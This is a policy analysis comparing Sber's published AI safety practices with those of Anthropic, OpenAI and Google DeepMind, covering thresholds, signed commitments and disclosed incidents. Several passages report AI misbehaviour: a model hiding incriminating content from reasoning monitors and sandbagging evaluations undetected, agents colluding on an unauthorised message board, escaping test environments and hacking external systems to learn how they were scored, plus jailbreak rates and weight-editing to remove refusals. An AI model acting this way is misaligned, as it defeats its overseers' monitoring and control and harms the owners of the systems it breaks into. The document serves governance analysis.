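A developer first chooses which kinds of harm to watch for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for AI research and misalignment. None of Anthropic's thresholds concerns cyberattacks, so the company went beyond its own list when it restricted Mythos, the model that Sber's Kuznetsov called a cyberweapon.

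Within each area, the developer describes the level of ability it treats as dangerous. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons applies to a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results. Its higher threshold applies to a model that could replace the few hundred specialists from whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to design a new weapon.

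Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the hardest to apply. A model crosses it if it could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. At double speed, two ordinary years of progress happen in one. If developers use three times as much computing power each year and better algorithms add another factor of three, the ordinary yearly gain is 9, and the gain at double speed is 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July, and admits that it has been difficult to put into practice. The threshold addresses the danger of recursive self-improvement, for which Russia's Code has no test.

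A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger protection. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to use filters at least as robust as those it first introduced for the purpose, vet the trusted users it exempts from them, pay people who find ways round them, and defend the weights against theft. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical.

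Each company ultimately judges itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the directors, must also approve. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Google DeepMind added a section on governance in April. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new "tracked" capability levels but found the governance section thin and the company still reliant on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

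Anthropic gives its employees some means of objecting. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must give at least 200 employees the unredacted version. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously to more than one person, whereas Sber has no hotline for AI.

### One threshold, from test to consequence

OpenAI applied its Critical threshold for the first time in August 2026, to a model called Astra, and published an account as it went. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only the goal.

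On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule this out for Astra. That doubt triggered the first measures. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Automated monitors read the model's written reasoning, and staff can interrupt the model.

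OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that were new to the testers. In a trial led by experts, it wrote a file that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was over the threshold.

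OpenAI then had to show that it could stop both malicious users and the model itself from doing severe harm. It trained Astra to refuse more firmly, and Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's refusals), against 59% for Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would get past Astra's refusals at least once in five tries about 36% of the time, and past Sol's about 93% of the time. Refusals alone are therefore not enough, so OpenAI added filters, closer monitoring of suspicious accounts and limits on access. A small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking functions first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

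These measures are expensive and take time. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The threshold did not cause all of the delay. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that pause affected Astra too. OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August.

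OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after confirming that the model was Critical. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, the company admitted that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol could and is less likely to put anything incriminating in it. This matters because the monitoring relies partly on that reasoning. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation on purpose, it did so undetected.

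OpenAI defined its Critical threshold well before it had a model that could cross it, but the 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified what it would do about such a model. OpenAI worked out much of its response in August, when Astra was already running on its computers. It also ran the decisive tests itself and decided that its own safeguards were sufficient. Still, an outsider can follow OpenAI's argument from the definition to the release and say where it is weak, whereas Sber has published no such argument for GigaChat 4.

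### Who signed what

Three international or American agreements matter here, and no Russian company has signed any of them.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies had promised to publish their approach to frontier safety and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The 16 included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More companies signed up to February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), but no Russian company is among the original or later signatories. The leaders' statement from the same summit, in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names ten countries and the European Union. China is not among them,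 so a company could sign the commitments even though its head of government had not joined the leaders' statement.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is an American agreement. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the signatories were the chief executives of Nvidia, Google, Meta and Anthropic, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord urges developers to track dangerous abilities, put a dedicated team in charge of safety controls, hire an outside auditor, and have independent directors oversee the work. It is voluntary, and the companies were already doing several of these things. Reuters reported that in December the White House said the six had agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year.

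The Paris Call of 9 November brings together governments, companies and campaigners, a wider mix of members than either of the other two recent texts. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, because it omitted Japan's Sakana AI. Google signed neither version. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut down any model operations within their control, including during training. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris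 Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks teeth.

None of these texts lists who was invited, so it is unclear whether the organisers asked any Russian company to sign. American and EU sanctions on Sber make an invitation to Washington hard to imagine and one to Paris unlikely. The Canadian version of the Paris text states that it remains open to new endorsements and sets no condition about nationality. A Russian company could therefore have asked to sign, though acceptance would have been a political decision.

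### The practices side by side

The Sber column in the table covers only what the bank has made public.

| Practice | Sber | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Five, since March 2021; compulsory for employees | Anthropic's constitution for its models, OpenAI's Model Spec, Google's AI Principles |
| Signed code | Russia's AI Ethics Code, October 2021 | Seoul commitments and White House accord (all three); Paris Call (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
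| Framework with thresholds | None | All three: Anthropic (July 2026), Google DeepMind (April 2026), OpenAI (April 2025, revision promised) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | None for GigaChat | All three run them; OpenAI gave scores and described attacks for Astra |
| Outside testing | No outside test of dangerous abilities; researchers have measured political refusals on their own initiative | METR reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report; OpenAI uses outside testers; Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate" |
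| Incident disclosure | None for GigaChat | OpenAI: 19 cases by mid-October 2026; Anthropic: agents that left a test environment |
| Rules on open weights | No limits; flagship weights free under the MIT licence | No common rule; Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged in Paris the risk of people removing safeguards |
| Statement on pausing | No promise to pause | Anthropic: promises to delay in two situations; OpenAI: paused some training in summer 2026 |

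The wording on outside parties comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. In the first two rows, Sber has much the same kind of document as the others. The gap between them begins in the third row, where a promise starts to depend on a measurement. The Western developers have promised very little on open weights, so Sber does not fall short of any standard they have set for themselves there.

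### What the Western promises are worth

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023. Until February 2026, it was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

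Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model over the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, in which case it will match them. Neither covers a close race with a careless rival, when a delay would disadvantage Anthropic most and perhaps be most needed. Anthropic also can't have strong evidence about a company that publishes nothing, so if GigaChat ever reached the frontier, Sber's silence alone would release Anthropic from the second promise.

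Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the original idea, which he developed with METR, was meant partly to force companies to hurry with their safety work, since they could not train the next model without it. Anthropic's new policy keeps some of that pressure through a published "roadmap", but the company describes the roadmap's contents as public goals, not hard commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, is milder. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep, but adds that much depends on how other companies react.

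Anthropic's old promise had some value while people believed it, but its withdrawal shows how much a voluntary commitment can change within a few years. The company's new policy is hard to reconcile with the commitments it signed in Seoul, where companies promised not to deploy a model with unmanageable risks and made no exception for competition. OpenAI also makes an exception for competition, saying it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

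Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no rule required the delay.

METR, an independent group that tests AI models and helped to invent these policies, has also criticized Anthropic's assessment of its own safety. In an October review, it examined the part of Anthropic's Risk Report that called the risk from misaligned models low as of July 2026, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It was not confident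 that the company's methods would detect a rise in risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The last finding is a reason for caution about published documents in general, including those that make Western developers look better than Sber. The public version alone would have given readers too favourable an impression, and they know this only because Anthropic let an outsider see the rest and publish an unflattering conclusion.

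OpenAI has given outsiders the most to criticise. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the Hugging Face break-in in July, apparently mostly to learn how the evaluation they were taking was scored. No fraudster was behind them, so the break-in is a counterexample to Gref's claim three months later that AI can't yet get out of control by itself, although OpenAI lost control only temporarily.

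There are nineteen published cases involving OpenAI's agents and none involving GigaChat, but this does not mean that OpenAI's agents behave worse. A company can report no incidents because it had none, did not look for them, or kept them quiet, and outsiders cannot tell which. Before the break-in, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. Sber has reason to look for incidents because its MARS agents attack the bank's own technology, which is close to what OpenAI's agents were doing before they attacked someone else's technology.

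When a developer discloses a failure, outsiders can learn how it happened, which they could hardly guess, and check the remedy. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the runs and Astra in none. Astra may have recognised the test, a possibility that sceptics can raise only because OpenAI described it. Other developers, including Sber, can build the same test for their own models.

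Companies do not always disclose incidents fully or promptly. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September, Information Age reported. Companies that do disclose can face legal action. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, and the European Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that agents left their test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters. A company that saw this and had no duty to report would be tempted to keep quiet, which is a good argument for a legal duty.

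Western chief executives also talk about catastrophe differently from Sber's managers. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Paris text that Anthropic and OpenAI signed lists loss of control among the risks. Gref dismisses that risk and mostly fears other people's AI, while the Western executives warn about their own products. Their warnings may be partly self-serving, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful and rich companies can follow strict rules more easily. They also keep building the technology they say they fear, whereas Gref's conduct is at least consistent with his words. But because Altman and Amodei have publicly acknowledged the danger, they have to answer questions about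 it, while Gref has said much less that critics can hold him to.

### Whether the comparison is fair to Sber

Safety frameworks are meant for dangerous models, and GigaChat may not be one. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and had its first Critical one in August. If GigaChat lags by 12 to 14 months, as Gref's estimates imply, it would reach High between February and April 2027 and Critical between August and October 2027. Sber could therefore argue that it won't need a policy on hacking for some months.

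Biology is a harder case. OpenAI was already preparing in June 2025 for models at the High level in biology, and with the same lag a Russian model would reach that level between June and August 2026. GigaChat 4 came out in November. This estimate is rough because the lag is an average, and a model can be a year behind in coding and two years behind in virology. Testing would settle the question. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer's case that its model will not commit serious sabotage may at first rest mostly on the model's limited ability, and METR's best guess about Anthropic itself rested largely on the same ground. If the tests were good, Sber might need only a few pages to make such a case.

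Sber also has less computing power than its American rivals, so monitoring that takes 20% as much computing as the work being monitored would burden it more. That is a reason to excuse it from some of what OpenAI does, but a weaker reason to excuse it from evaluations before a release, which a company runs once for each model.

Sanctions explain why Sber is absent from the lists of signatories, but not why it has no framework. A company can publish thresholds on its own website without an invitation, as Anthropic did eight months before the Seoul summit. The AI Alliance could also draw up a common framework for Russian developers, as it did with the Code. Outside testing is harder to arrange, because a Western group could probably not take money from a bank under sanctions. But such a group could test any model with open weights without a contract or Sber's permission.

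Developers outside the West show how much of the gap is a matter of geography. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published frameworks of 12 companies, and two of them are G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Naver of South Korea. Naver is a useful match for Sber. It is a large national company, known for models that are strong in its own language, and it is not usually counted among the leaders, yet it has published a framework. G42 has close ties to Abu Dhabi's rulers, and METR lists it among the eight companies that state conditions for halting development. (Anthropic is also among the eight, though since February its conditions have been much narrower.)

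Sber's silence is ordinary by the standard of the Chinese companies it competes with. Zhipu.ai, which makes the GLM models that Sber chose for its comparison with GigaChat 4, signed the Seoul commitments, but neither it nor any other Chinese developer is among the 12 that METR lists as having a safety framework. A signature from outside the West has therefore not always led to a framework. Gref says these Chinese companies are ahead of Sber, so it is harder for them to argue that their models are too weak to matter.

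GigaChat 4's open weights make it easier to inspect than the flagship of any of the three Western developers. But if a tester finds a danger in it, the weights are already public, and Sber can no longer take most of the measures OpenAI took with Astra, such as monitoring and limiting access. Even the shutdown mechanism in the Paris text applies only to operations within the developer's control.

Anthropic recommends that developers of a model over its lower weapons threshold make a strong case that thieves could not do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. It is hard to see how a developer who releases the weights openly could make that case. The Paris signatories, who include Mistral and Hugging Face, mention "abliteration", the removal of a model's refusals by editing its weights. They acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models,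 but go no further.

Sber has not published this kind of check, but OpenAI has. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker could make of it. The copy stayed below OpenAI's High capability level, and the company published its method. Sber could do the same with GigaChat 5 before the release. It would have to decide beforehand what result would lead it to withhold the weights, which would amount to a framework with a single threshold.

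Sber could also argue that the state controls it and so has less need of its public promises. The Finance Ministry can ask for test results at any time, and perhaps it does. American practice is fairly similar. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a voluntary government review of frontier models that the companies agreed to in August, on terms the public can't read. A secret White House review is no easier to check than one by a Russian ministry.

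The American companies, however, also publish their own accounts, and people outside the federal government can act on them, as California did when it sued OpenAI. A Russian region that wanted to sue Sber over GigaChat would first need to know of an incident, and would then be suing a company whose supervisory board the finance minister chairs.
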